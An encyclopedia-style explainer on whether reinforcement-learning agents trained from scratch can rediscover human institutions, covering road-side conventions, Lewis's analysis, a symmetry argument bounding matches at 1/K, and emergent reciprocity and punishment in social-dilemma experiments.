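# Whether historically contingent human institutions can be rediscovered by learning from scratch

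## What does it mean to rediscover an institution from scratch?

An institution is a lasting system of shared rules and roles that organises behaviour, such as money, property, courts or traffic law. People normally learn these rules from other people, through upbringing, instruction and written law. Machines that learn by trial and error might in principle rediscover institutions without being taught them. To test this, researchers could place many such machines in one simulated world, let each pursue its own rewards, and see whether anything like an institution forms. People disagree about how much of human social life could be recovered this way and how much survives only in human records, and their arguments draw on game theory, philosophy and history as well as AI research.

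In *Learning Existing Social Conventions via Observationally Augmented Self-Play*, Lerer and Peysakhovich (2018) simulated road traffic in a small town, a grid on which ten agents travel from one goal to the next. An agent gains 1 point for reaching a goal and loses 5 for running into another agent and 0.1 for running into a wall. It sees only what is close to it. The researchers trained 20 separate populations. The agents learned to avoid collisions by keeping to one side of the road, but some populations settled on the left and others on the right. An agent from a left-driving population did badly among nine right-driving agents.

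If the town were in Estonia, the *Road Traffic Act* (Riigikogu, 2010) would require drivers on a two-way road to keep to the right. Agents that had settled on the left would have made no mistake by the standard of their own training. More training with the same agents would not correct them, because nothing in the grid, the goals or the penalties depends on Estonian law.

More realistic simulators can hide this gap. Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen (2026), in *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, trained simulated cars on a detailed map of the Estonian city of Tartu. The map connects lanes only where a vehicle may legally move from one to the next, and a car loses points for facing the wrong way in its lane. A car that keeps right on this map has therefore learned to follow lanes that were already laid out for right-hand driving. The simulator in *TerraZero* (2026) likewise builds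 left- or right-hand driving into each map's lane geometry. Before crediting agents with discovering a convention, one has to check whether the designers built it into the simulator.

### Learning from rewards

All of these simulators are settings for reinforcement learning. An agent, here a program, observes its situation, picks an action, and then receives a number called the reward. The agent's policy is the rule that links situations to actions. Training adjusts the policy so that actions that led to more reward become more frequent. The aim is a high total reward over time, usually with later rewards discounted. For Lerer and Peysakhovich's traffic agents, each step of delay multiplied a reward by 0.99, so a point 50 steps away counted as about 0.6 of a point now.

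Duéñez-Guzmán, Sadedin and colleagues (2024), in *A social path to human-like artificial intelligence*, stress that a reinforcement learning algorithm produces its own data by acting, while other methods learn from a fixed collection. They add that reinforcement learning strengthens only behaviour that already occurs at least occasionally. If a useful behaviour is so elaborate that it almost never occurs by chance, the algorithm has nothing to strengthen, and the agent can keep repeating what it already does.

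Self-play, in which an agent learns by interacting with copies of itself or with other agents in training, avoids part of this difficulty. As Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues point out, a beginner who trained against a grandmaster would never win and so would never receive a reward to learn from, but it would sometimes win against other beginners. The ten drivers in the grid town learned by self-play in this broad sense, since each adapted to nine others who were also adapting.

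If self-play settles, it settles in an equilibrium, a set of strategies in which no participant can gain by changing only their own. Suppose two cars meet daily on a narrow street. If both drivers keep left, they pass safely, and a driver who alone switched to the right would meet the other head-on. The same reasoning applies if both keep right, so there are two equilibria.

### Conventions, norms and institutions

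A convention is one of several workable ways to coordinate, which each person follows because the others do. The philosopher David Lewis gave the standard analysis in 1969, and *Convention for One Thought* (2026) still describes it as arguably the received view. Widespread behaviour alone does not make a convention. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy counts driving on the right in the United States and rules of dress and etiquette as conventions, but not eating, sleeping or breathing, which everybody does.

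A norm is a rule of behaviour that members of a group expect one another to follow and whose breach tends to bring disapproval or punishment, either of which is called a sanction. Norms and conventions overlap, since the police will fine a driver on the wrong side of the road, but the incentives can differ sharply. Drivers who disagree about sides mostly lose a few seconds while one of them swerves. A successful thief gains at the victim's expense, and so has a reason to break the rule that a wrong-side driver lacks. Troitzsch (2018), in *Can Lawlike Rules Emerge without the Intervention of Legislators?*, draws this contrast and adds an anecdote about where norms come from. In German university seminars of the late 1960s, no student objected to others smoking. Two decades later, some non-smokers began asking smokers to stop because they had learned that passive smoking harmed them.

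The sociologist Jonathan Turner, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Institutions*, defines an institution as a complex of positions, roles, norms and values that organises fairly stable patterns of activity around fundamental problems, such as producing the resources that sustain life. Theorists disagree about what holds such a complex together. *Institutions, Rules, and Equilibria* compares accounts of institutions as rules that guide and constrain behaviour, as equilibria of strategic games, and as systems of "constitutive" rules, which assign a status to physical things, as when pieces of paper count as money.

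The choice between these accounts affects what counts as a rediscovery. If an institution is an equilibrium, a population of agents has money once everybody accepts the same token because everybody else does, and an observer can establish this from behaviour alone. If institutions are constitutive rules, the agents must also treat the token as having a status that carries rights and duties. Experiments with learning agents fit the equilibrium account most easily, which makes it convenient for experimenters but doesn't show that it is right.

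### Historical contingency

Ballinger (2008), in *Classifying Contingency in the Social Sciences*, collected eight uses of the word "contingent", including chance, free will, path dependence and unpredictability, and concluded that it had too many to be useful. One definition that fits the present problem comes from the philosopher Yemima Ben-Menahem (1997), who proposed in *Historical contingency* that an outcome is more contingent, and less necessary, the more sensitive it is to initial conditions. On this account, a rule is historically contingent if it depends on particular past events, so that slightly different beginnings would have led to a different rule.

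Contingency in this sense comes in degrees and is not the same as chance. Bouterse (2016), in *Nature and history*, pictures possible histories as lines that start close together. Even if each state of the world determines the next, these lines may converge or diverge, and where they diverge, a small change at the start makes a large difference later. For example, one can believe that the First World War had sufficient causes and also that Europe might have avoided it if Archduke Franz Ferdinand had survived in Sarajevo.

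Ben-Menahem's definition has a practical use in simulations because experimenters can rerun them, which historians cannot do with 1914. In Lerer and Peysakhovich's 20 populations, keeping to one side recurred, but the choice of side varied. Troitzsch ran a different model 240 times, in which 200 commuters start on a random side of the street. When two cars block each other, one driver may change sides, taking into account what other drivers do. In 235 runs, every car ended on the same side. This result is impressive, but it is partly due to the rule for changing sides, which Troitzsch wrote by hand and which already steers drivers toward the majority. The agents in the grid town had no such rule and had to learn to coordinate from their rewards.

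A contingent rule is not necessarily arbitrary, if "arbitrary" means that the alternatives would be just as good. As Bouterse notes, economists use path dependence to explain why inferior institutions survive. Early events lock a society into an institution, and leaving it becomes difficult. A clumsy law that persists for this reason is contingent but worse than the alternatives, so a population of learners that failed to reproduce it might be better off.

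### Three meanings of "from scratch"

In the strictest sense, learning from scratch happens in a closed population with no human contact, like the ten drivers in the grid town. Any rules these agents have must come from their interactions, their starting conditions and the world their designers made. Because people design that world, a population can be more or less closed, as the map of Tartu shows.

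An agent may also start with no knowledge and learn by interacting with people. It has not read human texts or imitated anyone, but its rewards depend on what people do, so they carry information about local conventions. On an Estonian road, it would learn to keep to the right when it first met oncoming traffic. Other rules would take longer to learn. Most legal systems have a limitation period, after which a court will no longer hear a claim. An agent that learned only from consequences might discover this rule when a court refused to hear a claim it had filed too late.

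A model trained on the human record, meaning texts, demonstrations and logs that preserve human behaviour and rules, can inherit social rules without rediscovering them. For example, it can learn which side of the road to drive on directly from the statute. People sometimes describe such a system as having worked out the rules by itself, because nobody programmed them in one by one. The record also limits what a model can predict. Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues give the example of an algorithm trained on all human knowledge before the double-slit experiment, which helped to start quantum theory. The algorithm would have had no way of predicting the result.

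In this dispute, learning from scratch means learning from an agent's own actions and rewards, without human demonstrations or texts. This includes a closed population, whose agents interact only with each other, and a live learner, which interacts with people. It excludes a model trained on human records. The closed population is the harder test, because a live learner can pick up from people what it could never have invented.

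### What exactly would come back?

Even for a given learner, "rediscovering property" could mean several things. Agents might serve the same function as property by finding some way to settle disputes over goods. They might arrive at property itself, which is one type of institution that serves this function, though queues, rationing or plain force can also decide who gets what. Or they might reproduce a specific rule, such as one country's limitation period for claims to stolen goods.

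| Level of description | Roads | Goods | Exchange |
|---|---|---|---|
| Function | Cars do not meet head-on | People settle disputes over goods | People trade without each having to want what the other offers |
| Type of institution | Everyone keeps to one side | Property | Money |
| Particular rule | Estonians keep right | One country's limitation period | Estonians pay in euros |

Whether learning agents would rediscover an institution depends on how specifically we describe it. In trade, for example, a baker who wants shoes may find that the shoemaker wants fish, not bread. Any group that trades much will run into this problem, and learning agents would plausibly find some way around it. It is less certain that they would find money, a token that each accepts because the others will accept it in turn, since they might keep a ledger of debts instead. They would not arrive at the euro, with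 its hundred cents. Estonians have paid in roubles, kroons and, since 2011, euros, so even a society that has money throughout can change its currency.

*The (Im)possible Ways of History* (Bakaiev, 2019) uses the First World War to illustrate that the more specifically an event is described, the fewer causes could have produced it and the more contingent it looks. Nationalism, imperialism and the conflict in the Balkans made a war between the European powers likely at some point, but they did much less to make it likely to begin on 28 July 1914.

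This makes it easy for both sides of the dispute to cheat. An optimist can describe an institution so loosely that almost any orderly behaviour counts as a rediscovery, and a sceptic can add detail until nothing does. To prevent this, researchers should fix the description before looking at the result and make it specific enough that an experiment could fail to match it. "Everyone keeps to one side" is specific enough, since five of Troitzsch's runs failed to match it. Troitzsch's sparse towns also show that the problem the institution solves has to be present. Where trips were short and drivers rarely encountered one another, left-driving and right-driving districts could exist in the same street network, and the cars didn't need a common rule.

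### The thesis and the resistance to it

An institution has a functional core, which any group with the same problem would need in some form, and arbitrary details, which could have been different and worked about as well. The 1949 Geneva Convention on Road Traffic, which Troitzsch quotes, separates the two. It requires traffic going in the same direction to keep to the same side of the road, uniformly within each country, but lets each country choose the side.

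The disputed thesis is that agents who learn from scratch can recover the functional core of human norms, especially reciprocity and sanctioning, but must learn the arbitrary details of law, etiquette and property from the human record. On this view, when two conventions yield equal rewards, an agent cannot tell from the rewards which one a society uses. The thesis interests AI researchers largely because of the "bitter lesson", Richard Sutton's 2019 claim that general methods that exploit growing computation beat methods built on researchers' knowledge of a domain.

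One objection to the thesis is that the details are not arbitrary. A rule that looks interchangeable in isolation may fit with many others. Right-hand driving, for example, goes with the position of the steering wheel, the aim of the headlamps and the side on which buses have their doors, so a country could not easily change the rule alone. Rules of etiquette may also serve purposes that an outsider cannot see. If so, details look arbitrary in a sparse simulation because it leaves out their purposes, and agents in a richer world might rediscover more of them than the thesis implies.

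The opposite objection is that the core may not emerge unaided, and that designers may supply part of it through the rewards and the training. Lerer and Peysakhovich give a clear example with their version of the Stag Hunt, a standard game about risky cooperation. Two agents move about a small grid. Stepping on a plant earns 1 point. Stepping on the stag earns each agent 5 points if they do it together, and nothing if one does it alone. Hunting together earns far more and is stable once established. Yet two agents who learned together did not come to hunt together in any of the training runs, because going for the stag is a waste of time early on, while the partner is still incompetent. To get agents that hunted, the researchers had to change the game, setting the value of plants to zero and giving 0.1 points for a lone attempt on the stag. This is one small game with one kind of learning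 algorithm, so it cannot show that cooperation always needs such help.

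## Why can a learner's rewards not tell it which convention a society uses?

David Lewis's analysis of convention describes what the grid town's left-driving and right-driving populations had in common. A short proof explains why neither population could have learned from further training which side an outside society uses.

### Lewis's analysis

Lewis began with coordination problems, in which people can match their actions in more than one way and everyone gains by matching. The two drivers who meet daily on a narrow street face such a problem. Suppose each gets 1 if they pass smoothly and 0 if they block each other. The first number in each cell is driver A's payoff and the second is driver B's.

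| | B keeps left | B keeps right |
|---|---|---|
| **A keeps left** | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |
| **A keeps right** | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |

The two cells with 1, 1 are the equilibria.

Under Lewis's definition, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Convention* (2007) quotes in full, a convention is a regularity in how the members of a population behave in a recurring situation. Everyone must conform to it and expect everyone else to conform. They must also have roughly the same preferences about the possible outcomes, and each must prefer that everyone conform if nearly everyone does. There must be an incompatible alternative that each would want everyone to follow if nearly everyone already did. All of this must be common knowledge, meaning that everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on.

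The condition about an alternative makes conventions arbitrary. The philosopher Tyler Burge objected that people need not know of the alternative. He imagined an isolated society whose members believe, on religious grounds, that theirs is the only possible language. Burge still counts their language as conventional, because with similar effort they could have learned another that served them about as well. Agents that train in isolation are in much the same position, since nothing in their experience points to a second convention. Simulated drivers also lack the mutual knowledge that Lewis required. In *Measuring Conventionality* (2020), the philosopher Cailin O'Connor offers a less demanding notion that fits them better. It requires only a stable, self-reinforcing pattern of behaviour that could have been otherwise.

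### The relabelling argument

Swapping "left" and "right" throughout the payoff table leaves it unchanged. A learner that receives only these payoffs therefore gets the same evidence whichever side an outside society uses.

*"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2020) makes this idea precise for much richer settings. It defines a symmetry as a relabelling of states, observations and actions that does not change how actions affect the world, what the agents observe or what rewards they receive. In the paper's example, a robot moves around a room with its goal in the middle. Turning the map upside down and swapping the actions "up" and "down" gives the robot the same problem.

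Suppose a game has K conventions and, for any two of them, some symmetry of the game turns one into the other. Suppose also that the learning method treats all labels alike, so relabelling the game before training only relabels the results. Then, if φ is a relabelling, the method is as likely to reach convention c in the game G as φ(c) in the relabelled game φ(G). When φ is a symmetry, φ(G) is G, so the method is as likely to reach φ(c) as c. Since a symmetry links every pair, all K conventions are equally likely. If training always ends in one of them, each has probability 1/K.

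The outside society has settled on one of the K conventions, and its choice had no influence on the training, so the learner matches it with probability 1/K. More training can make the agents more likely to reach some convention, but it cannot raise the chance of a match above 1/K. The designers could repeat the training until every convention had turned up, but all of them would earn the same reward, so the designers could not tell from the rewards which one the society uses.

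Hu and colleagues illustrate the problem with ten levers. Two strangers each pull one without communicating and earn a point only if they pull the same one. Because nothing distinguishes the levers, they can only choose at random, so they succeed one time in ten.

Designers could stop treating labels equally, for example by numbering the levers and having every agent take the lowest number when there is a tie. Other-play, the training method that Hu and colleagues proposed for coordination among strangers, trains each agent with partners who see a randomly relabelled version of the game, so that agents cannot come to rely on labels. In *A New Formalism, Method and Open Issues for Zero-Shot Coordination*, Treutlein, Dennis and colleagues (2021) found that even this method sometimes needs a tie-breaking rule, because several incompatible strategies may do equally well under it. If all designers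 adopt the same rule, their agents will coordinate, but they will match an outside society only if the rule happens to pick the lever that society uses. If the numbering has nothing to do with that lever, the chance of a match is still 1/K.

Hu and colleagues show that a small difference in rewards can help strangers coordinate. They lower the reward for one lever to 0.9. The nine better levers still look alike, so two strangers who each pull one of those at random can expect only about 0.11 points. But both can identify the odd lever, and they get 0.9 points if they both pull it. Other-play finds this solution, but it is the wrong one for joining an established group, because agents that learned together will have settled on one of the 1-point levers. Treutlein and colleagues note that an agent with such partners can do no better than choose among those nine at random.

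### How much information is missing?

One bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question whose answers are equally likely. Each such answer halves the number of candidates, so identifying one of K equally likely conventions takes log₂ K bits. That is 1 bit for the side of the road and about 3.3 bits for the ten levers. Lerer and Peysakhovich also trained pairs of agents in which a speaker uses one of 20 symbols to tell a listener which of three landmarks to approach. There are 20 × 19 × 18 = 6,840 ways to give each landmark its own symbol, so a listener needs about 12.7 bits to identify an unfamiliar speaker's convention.

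Information about which convention a society uses has to come from the society. In the grid town, 20 observed actions, two from each of the ten drivers, were enough to steer an agent's training towards the side that the group used, though too few to teach an agent to drive by imitation alone. An agent that also trained on rewards could learn from them how to reach goals and avoid collisions, so it needed the observations mainly to choose a side.

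Suppose a society has 20 conventions, each with two equally good options, such as keeping left or right, or writing the day or the month first in a date. If the choices are independent, there are 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 combinations. A learner trained in isolation would match 10 of the 20 conventions on average, but it would match all of them only about once in 1,048,576 tries. To be sure of matching them all, it needs 20 bits of information about the society's choices.

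Twenty bits is less than three letters of ordinary computer text, which take up 24, so the argument does not imply that a learner needs a vast archive of human behaviour to settle its arbitrary choices. But the count leaves out the information needed to identify the 20 questions, which may be harder than answering them. The total is also lower if the answers are correlated. For example, if countries that drive on the left nearly always put the steering wheel on the right, a learner that knows one of these facts gains almost nothing from the other.

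### When the options are unequal

Real alternatives are seldom exact mirror images. O'Connor considers a game in which two people get 1 each if both choose A, x each if both choose B, and nothing if they choose differently. Suppose that people meet at random and tend to imitate those who do well. If a share q of the population plays B, a B-player earns qx on average and an A-player earns 1 − q, so B spreads whenever q exceeds 1/(1 + x). When x is 1, this threshold is one half. When x is 50, it is about 2%, so if every starting mixture is equally likely, the population ends up at B about 98% of the time. The set of starting points that lead to an equilibrium is called its basin of attraction.

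The convention that pays more does not always have the larger basin. Bergin and Lipman (1996), in *Evolution with State-Dependent Mutations*, discuss a game with the following payoffs to each player:

| | Partner plays 1 | Partner plays 2 |
|---|---|---|
| **Play 1** | 8 | 0 |
| **Play 2** | 4 | 6 |

Everyone does best if all play action 1. But a player who doesn't know what the partner will do, and treats both actions as equally likely, expects 4 from action 1 and 5 from action 2, so economists call the convention of playing action 2 risk-dominant. Action 2 is the better reply whenever more than 40% of the others play it, so that convention's basin of attraction covers about 60% of the possible mixtures.

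Two papers used differences of this kind to predict long-run behavior by adding occasional mistakes. In H. Peyton Young's *The Evolution of Conventions* (1993), people drawn at random from a large population choose the best reply to a sample of past choices, but sometimes err. *Learning, Mutation, and Long Run Equilibria in Games* (Kandori, Mailath and Rob, 1993) studies a population in which successful strategies spread and random changes never stop. When mistakes are rare, the population typically spends almost all of its time at one convention, which in two-by-two games like the one above is the risk-dominant convention.

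If 100 people all play action 1, about 40 of them have to play 2 by mistake at the same time before action 2 becomes the best reply for the others. If all 100 play action 2, about 60 have to make the opposite mistake at once before action 1 becomes the best reply, which is far less likely. The population will therefore leave the first convention more readily, and over a long enough period it will spend most of its time at the second.

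That period may be extremely long. If each person errs independently one time in a hundred, 40 simultaneous errors happen about once in 10⁵² rounds. A society that worked like this would in practice keep the convention it settled on early in its history. Smaller groups can switch conventions much faster, as can societies in which people deal mostly with their neighbours.

Bergin and Lipman found that the prediction also depends on how error rates vary. People earning 6 may experiment more than people earning 8, who have little reason to try something else. Suppose the error rate is ε near the second convention but only ε^a near the first, where a is greater than 1. In the population of 100, the chance of leaving the first convention is then roughly proportional to ε^(40a), and the chance of leaving the second to ε^60. If a is above about 1.5, the prediction reverses, and the population spends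 most of its time at the convention that pays more. They prove more generally that suitable small error rates can lead to any long-run outcome that was possible without errors.

These results give a learner better odds than 1/K if it faces the same payoffs as the society and adapts in a similar way, but they don't help with exact ties. Driving on the left and driving on the right have equal payoffs and equal basins of attraction, so a population of drivers who all err at the same rate would, in the very long run, spend half its time on each side. In real countries, precedent can break the tie. In *The Economics of Convention*, Young (1996) describes conventions as growing out of many accumulated precedents, and uses the history of driving on the left in Europe as an example. An agent in a closed simulation has no access to those precedents.

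### Degrees of arbitrariness

If some conventions are likelier than others, arbitrariness is a matter of degree. Gasparri (2024), in *Inherent and probabilistic naturalness*, reports a growing consensus on this point, and O'Connor proposes a way to measure it. Her measure is entropy, the average amount of information one gains by learning which outcome occurred:

H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

Here pᵢ is the probability of outcome i. If two outcomes are equally likely, H is 1 bit. If their probabilities are 0.9 and 0.1, H is 0.9 × 0.152 + 0.1 × 3.322, or about 0.47 bits. If one outcome is certain, H is 0, and O'Connor regards a practice as not conventional at all only in this case.

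Learners would match a society on all 20 conventions far more often if the conventions split unevenly. Suppose each splits 90/10 across societies, still independently. A learner that always chose the more common option would match a randomly chosen society on all 20 with probability 0.9²⁰, or about 12%. A population of agents that reproduced the 90/10 odds would match on all 20 about once in 53 tries, compared with once in 1,048,576 for even splits. If most details of social life are split this unevenly, and learners face the same pressures as people, the thesis that the details must be inherited is much weaker.

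Societies favour one option more strongly in some cases than in others. O'Connor applies her measure to a survey of the division of labour in 185 cultures. Hunting large aquatic animals scores 0, because only men did it. Spinning, which is mostly women's work, scores 0.52, and making leather goods scores 0.99. She also applies it to the usual order of subject, verb and object in a survey of 402 languages. The order is subject, object, verb in 45% of them and subject, verb, object, as in English, in 42%. If all six possible orders were equally common, the entropy would be 2.59 bits, and two languages picked at random would share an order 17% of the time. With the surveyed frequencies, the entropy is 1.57 bits, and they share an order about 39% of the time.

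These numbers are not reliable forecasts of what isolated learners would do, because languages inherit features from common ancestors. A word order may be widespread because its speakers spread widely, not because it works better. O'Connor suggests comparing such data with models that contain only the payoffs, which would help separate the effects of usefulness from those of shared history.

Her measure also depends on how the researcher describes the options. She imagines two friends who choose each week between their two favourite films. If the researcher adds the unlikely option that they will sit and talk instead, the entropy rises, although the friends have not changed. Either side of the dispute can therefore also bias the result, by merging options until a rule looks inevitable or by splitting them until it looks arbitrary.

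### Focal points

People can often coordinate even where the relabelling argument implies they could only guess. The economist Thomas Schelling asked people when and where they would go to meet a friend in New York City on a given day if they could not communicate beforehand. Many places and times would have worked equally well, but most respondents chose noon at Grand Central Station. Schelling called such an option a focal point. Lewis used the idea to explain how conventions begin, saying that people choose the salient option, the one that stands out.

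Choosing whatever stands out can match a learner to a society only if the same option stands out to both. Hu and colleagues point out that focal points typically come from labels that mean something to the players because of a shared background. Grand Central Station, for example, stands out to people who know something about New York. In a simulated city of identical squares, the station is just another square, and a corner square may stand out more. If the designers marked the station as famous, they would be giving the learner part of the human record.

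Some focal points may need no shared culture. If a valley has only one bridge, both villagers and simulated agents might settle on it as a meeting place. The options are not symmetrical in this case, and agents can discover the difference from the environment, just as they can discover the lever with a reward of 0.9. An option can also stand out because people have passed on what it means to them, but a closed population can't use that kind of salience.

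Philosophers also dispute how much salience explains human conventions. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy recounts, Margaret Gilbert argued that noticing a prominent option gives one no reason to choose it, since one cannot assume that others will. Brian Skyrms used evolutionary models to argue that populations can reach a signalling convention by chance, without any salient option. Robert Sugden replied that such models assume shared salience, because any record of past behaviour fits many patterns. A visitor who has watched cars keep right for a week could infer that they always do so, or that they do so only until the end of the month. People dismiss the second idea because they share a sense of which patterns to project into the future. If Sugden is right, log₂ K bits is a minimum, because an artificial learner must also generalise from what it observes in a sufficiently human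 way.

### Which learners the argument covers

The bound of 1/K holds for a closed population whose learning method treats labels alike, in a world that contains no trace of the society's choice. It does not apply to the simulated cars in Tartu, because the lanes on their map already ran on the right. Nor does it apply to an agent that learns live among people, because its rewards depend on what those people do. Rewards cannot identify a convention when they would have been the same under any of the alternatives.

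Successes in chess, go and poker are consistent with this. Treutlein and colleagues note that in two-player games where one side's gain is the other's loss, all optimal strategies are interchangeable, at least against an optimal opponent. A chess program can therefore learn from self-play and beat people without knowing their customs, but a driver has to follow the same convention as other drivers.

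The proof also assumes that the agents reach one of the K conventions, so it cannot show that they would find the functional core of an institution. It applies most clearly when everyone wants to do what the others do. Lewis's definition of a convention requires each person to prefer that everyone conform, but a thief may be glad that others respect property and still prefer to steal. For encounters that recur indefinitely, Sugden describes a rule of reciprocity under which people cooperate until their partner cheats and then retaliate for a set number of rounds. He thinks this rule could become a convention, though it does not meet Lewis's definition. Cooperation and cheating earn different payoffs, so relabelling cannot turn one into the other, and the 1/K argument does not determine whether learners would find this rule.

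## Do reciprocity and sanctioning emerge when agents learn only from one another?

An isolated learner cannot learn from rewards which side of the road Estonians drive on, but it might learn to reciprocate, because cooperating and cheating lead to different rewards. Whether it does depends on the game and on how much of the behavior its designers have built in.

### Why reciprocity can pay

In the prisoner's dilemma, two players each decide whether to cooperate or defect without knowing what the other will do. A common version has these payoffs, with A's first:

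| | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| **A cooperates** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **A defects** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

A earns more by defecting whatever B does, getting 5 instead of 3 if B cooperates and 1 instead of 0 if B defects. The same is true for B. If they meet only once, both defect and get 1 each, although both would have got 3 by cooperating.

If they meet repeatedly, each can make the other pay for defecting. Suppose B follows a strategy called grim trigger, which means cooperating until A defects and defecting forever after that. Let δ be the discount factor, the weight that A gives to a point in the next round relative to a point now. If A always cooperates, A's total is

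3 + 3δ + 3δ² + … = 3/(1 − δ)

If A defects straight away, A gets 5 once and then at most 1 per round:

5 + δ + δ² + … = 5 + δ/(1 − δ)

Multiplying both totals by 1 − δ shows that cooperating is at least as good as defecting when 3 ≥ 5 − 4δ, which means δ ≥ (5 − 3)/(5 − 1) = 0.5. With δ at 0.9, cooperating earns 30 and defecting earns 14. With δ at 0.3, cooperating earns about 4.3 and defecting about 5.4, so an impatient A will defect.

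B's threat works because B meets A again, remembers what A did and can hurt A by withdrawing cooperation. In this calculation, A has no reason to spare anyone who cannot retaliate. Patience makes reciprocity possible, but mutual defection is still an equilibrium, and two players who start there can stay there, because even a patient player gets 0 instead of 1 by cooperating with a permanent defector.

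### What the theory leaves open

Grim trigger can enforce many arrangements besides steady cooperation. According to a group of results called the folk theorem (game theorists knew the original version in the 1950s, before anyone had published it), players who are patient enough can sustain virtually any average payoffs that the game can produce, as long as each player gets more than the lowest payoff the others could force on them. In the game above, a player can always get at least 1 by defecting. So A and B could cooperate in every round, or they could settle on a deal in which A defects every third round, B always cooperates, and any other departure ends cooperation for good. Under that deal, A would average about 3.67 and B would average only 2, which is still more than the 1 that B could guarantee by defecting.

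*Punishment allows the evolution of cooperation (or anything else) in sizable groups* (Boyd and Richerson, 1992) showed that punishing both rule-breakers and those who fail to punish them can stabilise a rule whether or not it benefits the group. Suppose that wearing a hat costs 1 point a day and going without one brings a fine of 4. Each person is better off wearing a hat, and the same calculation would apply if the rule required people to help repair a dam or observe a pointless taboo.

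The claim that learners can recover the core of human norms therefore needs careful wording. If agents discovered reciprocity and punishment, they would have the means to enforce rules, but the theory doesn't imply that those rules would be fair, useful, or the same as those of any human society.

### Who will do the punishing?

The example of the hats assumed that somebody hands out the fines. But punishing people takes effort and may provoke them, while everyone benefits from an orderly group. Henrich and Boyd (2001) note that those who punish defectors provide a public good, so cooperators who never punish can exploit them. This is the second-order free-rider problem. Unlike an ordinary free rider, who avoids the work, a second-order free rider does the work but leaves the enforcement to others.

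Suppose that in a group of ten, a member who punishes a shirker loses 2 points, and the shirker's behaviour then improves enough to give every member 1 point. The group gains 8 points overall, but the punisher ends up 1 point down and the other nine end up 1 point ahead, so each would rather someone else did the punishing. Henrich and Boyd add that if punishers did gain back what they lost, punishing might spread at first but could not exceed a modest frequency.

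The political scientist Robert Axelrod proposed metanorms, which *Evolution of Cooperation in LLM-Agent Societies* (2025) describes as second-order norms that extend punishment to people who fail to punish violators. This raises the same problem, since somebody has to bear the burden of punishing those people too. Once everyone expects such punishment, hardly anyone incurs it and the burden may be small. Learners that start from scratch have no such expectations, so they have to establish the system while punishment is still frequent and burdensome.

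Two players in a repeated prisoner's dilemma avoid this difficulty, because a player who refuses to cooperate with a persistent defector gains a point per round. We should therefore expect learners to find reciprocity between pairs more easily than punishment on behalf of a group.

### What independent learners do

*Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas* (Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues, 2017) studies social dilemmas in which cooperating or defecting takes many steps instead of a single choice. In its game Gathering, two agents collect apples worth 1 point each. Either can fire a beam that temporarily removes the other from the game after two hits. The agents learn independently, each treating the other as part of the environment.

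Agents could have used the beam as a sanction, for example against a rival that took too many apples. Firing it earned no reward in itself, so they had to learn any use for it from its effects in the game. After 40 million steps of training, agents fired often where apples grew back slowly or where a hit removed the rival for longer, and less often where apples were plentiful. They had learned to remove the rival so that they could take all the apples, which is closer to robbery than to punishment.

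Independent learners also rarely cooperated in a simpler game than Gathering, the repeated prisoner's dilemma. In the version used in *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness* (Foerster, Chen and colleagues, 2017), two cooperators lose 1 point each per round, two defectors lose 2 each, and a lone defector loses nothing while the partner loses 3. Grim trigger sustains cooperation in this game once δ reaches 0.5, and the researchers set it at 0.96. The agents could see what both had done in the previous round. Even so, over 50 training runs, independent learners averaged −1.98 points per round, almost exactly the −2 of permanent mutual defection.

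A likely explanation for this is that agents act more or less at random when they start learning, so they don't retaliate reliably. Defecting against such a partner brings an immediate gain, and once both agents have moved towards defection, neither has much cooperation left to reciprocate. Impatience cannot explain the result.

Foerster and colleagues therefore changed the learning rule. An independent learner adjusts its policy as if the other agent's policy were fixed. Their method, LOLA, also calculates how changing an agent's policy would alter its partner's next learning step. If an agent cooperates only with cooperators, its partner's learning will tend towards cooperation, which benefits the agent. Pairs of LOLA agents averaged −1.06 points. Their behaviour matched tit-for-tat (cooperating first, then copying the partner's last move) with a probability of 81.0%, compared with 20.8%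 for independent learners.

Nobody programmed these agents to play tit-for-tat. Foerster and colleagues contrast this with an earlier method by Lerer and Peysakhovich, in which agents learned a cooperative policy and a defecting one, then switched between them by a rule the designers wrote. But LOLA's designers did give each agent a reason to influence its partner. They also gave it direct access to the numbers that define the partner's policy, a kind of access no person has. In a harder game, where cooperating means leaving coins of the partner's colour alone, about 80% of the coins LOLA agents picked up were their own colour. When they had to infer the partner's policy from its behaviour, the figure fell to about 60%, not far above the 50% expected from agents that take every coin they can.

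New methods still usually start from the failure of independent learners to cooperate. *Self-Referenced Social Preferences* (2026) reports this failure for deep reinforcement learners in sequential social dilemmas, and reports that researchers commonly respond by changing the agents' objectives, for instance by adding other agents' rewards to their own. *Cooperation Without Shared Rewards via Reciprocal Q-Augmentation* (2026) keeps rewards private but builds reciprocity into the learning rule. Such methods may be good engineering, but they are weak evidence that agents can discover reciprocity, because the designers built some of it in.

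### Cooperation without a special learning rule

Two papers from 2026 provide better evidence. *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference* (Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues, 2026) used the same prisoner's dilemma as Foerster and colleagues, with 2 points added to every payoff. Each game lasted 100 rounds, and the agents could remember all the earlier rounds. They played half of their games against another learner and half against a fixed strategy, defined by five random probabilities of cooperating: one for the first round and one for each of the four possible outcomes of the previous round. Learners were not told which kind of opponent they faced.

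Over 10 runs, the agents converged on cooperation with both learning algorithms the researchers tried. When the researchers removed the random strategies, so that the agents learned only from one another, the agents ended in mutual defection. The same happened when the agents knew from the start whom they were facing.

To find out why, Weis and colleagues studied the process one step at a time. An agent that meets many unknown opponents learns to infer during a game how its opponent behaves, and to adapt, which makes it open to manipulation. Weis and colleagues froze such an agent and trained a new one against it. The new agent learned extortion, drawing the adaptable agent into cooperating while keeping the larger share of the reward. When the researchers trained two extorters against each other, each pressured the other to cooperate, and both became more cooperative. This last step was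 fragile with one of the algorithms, and some of its runs later fell back into defection.

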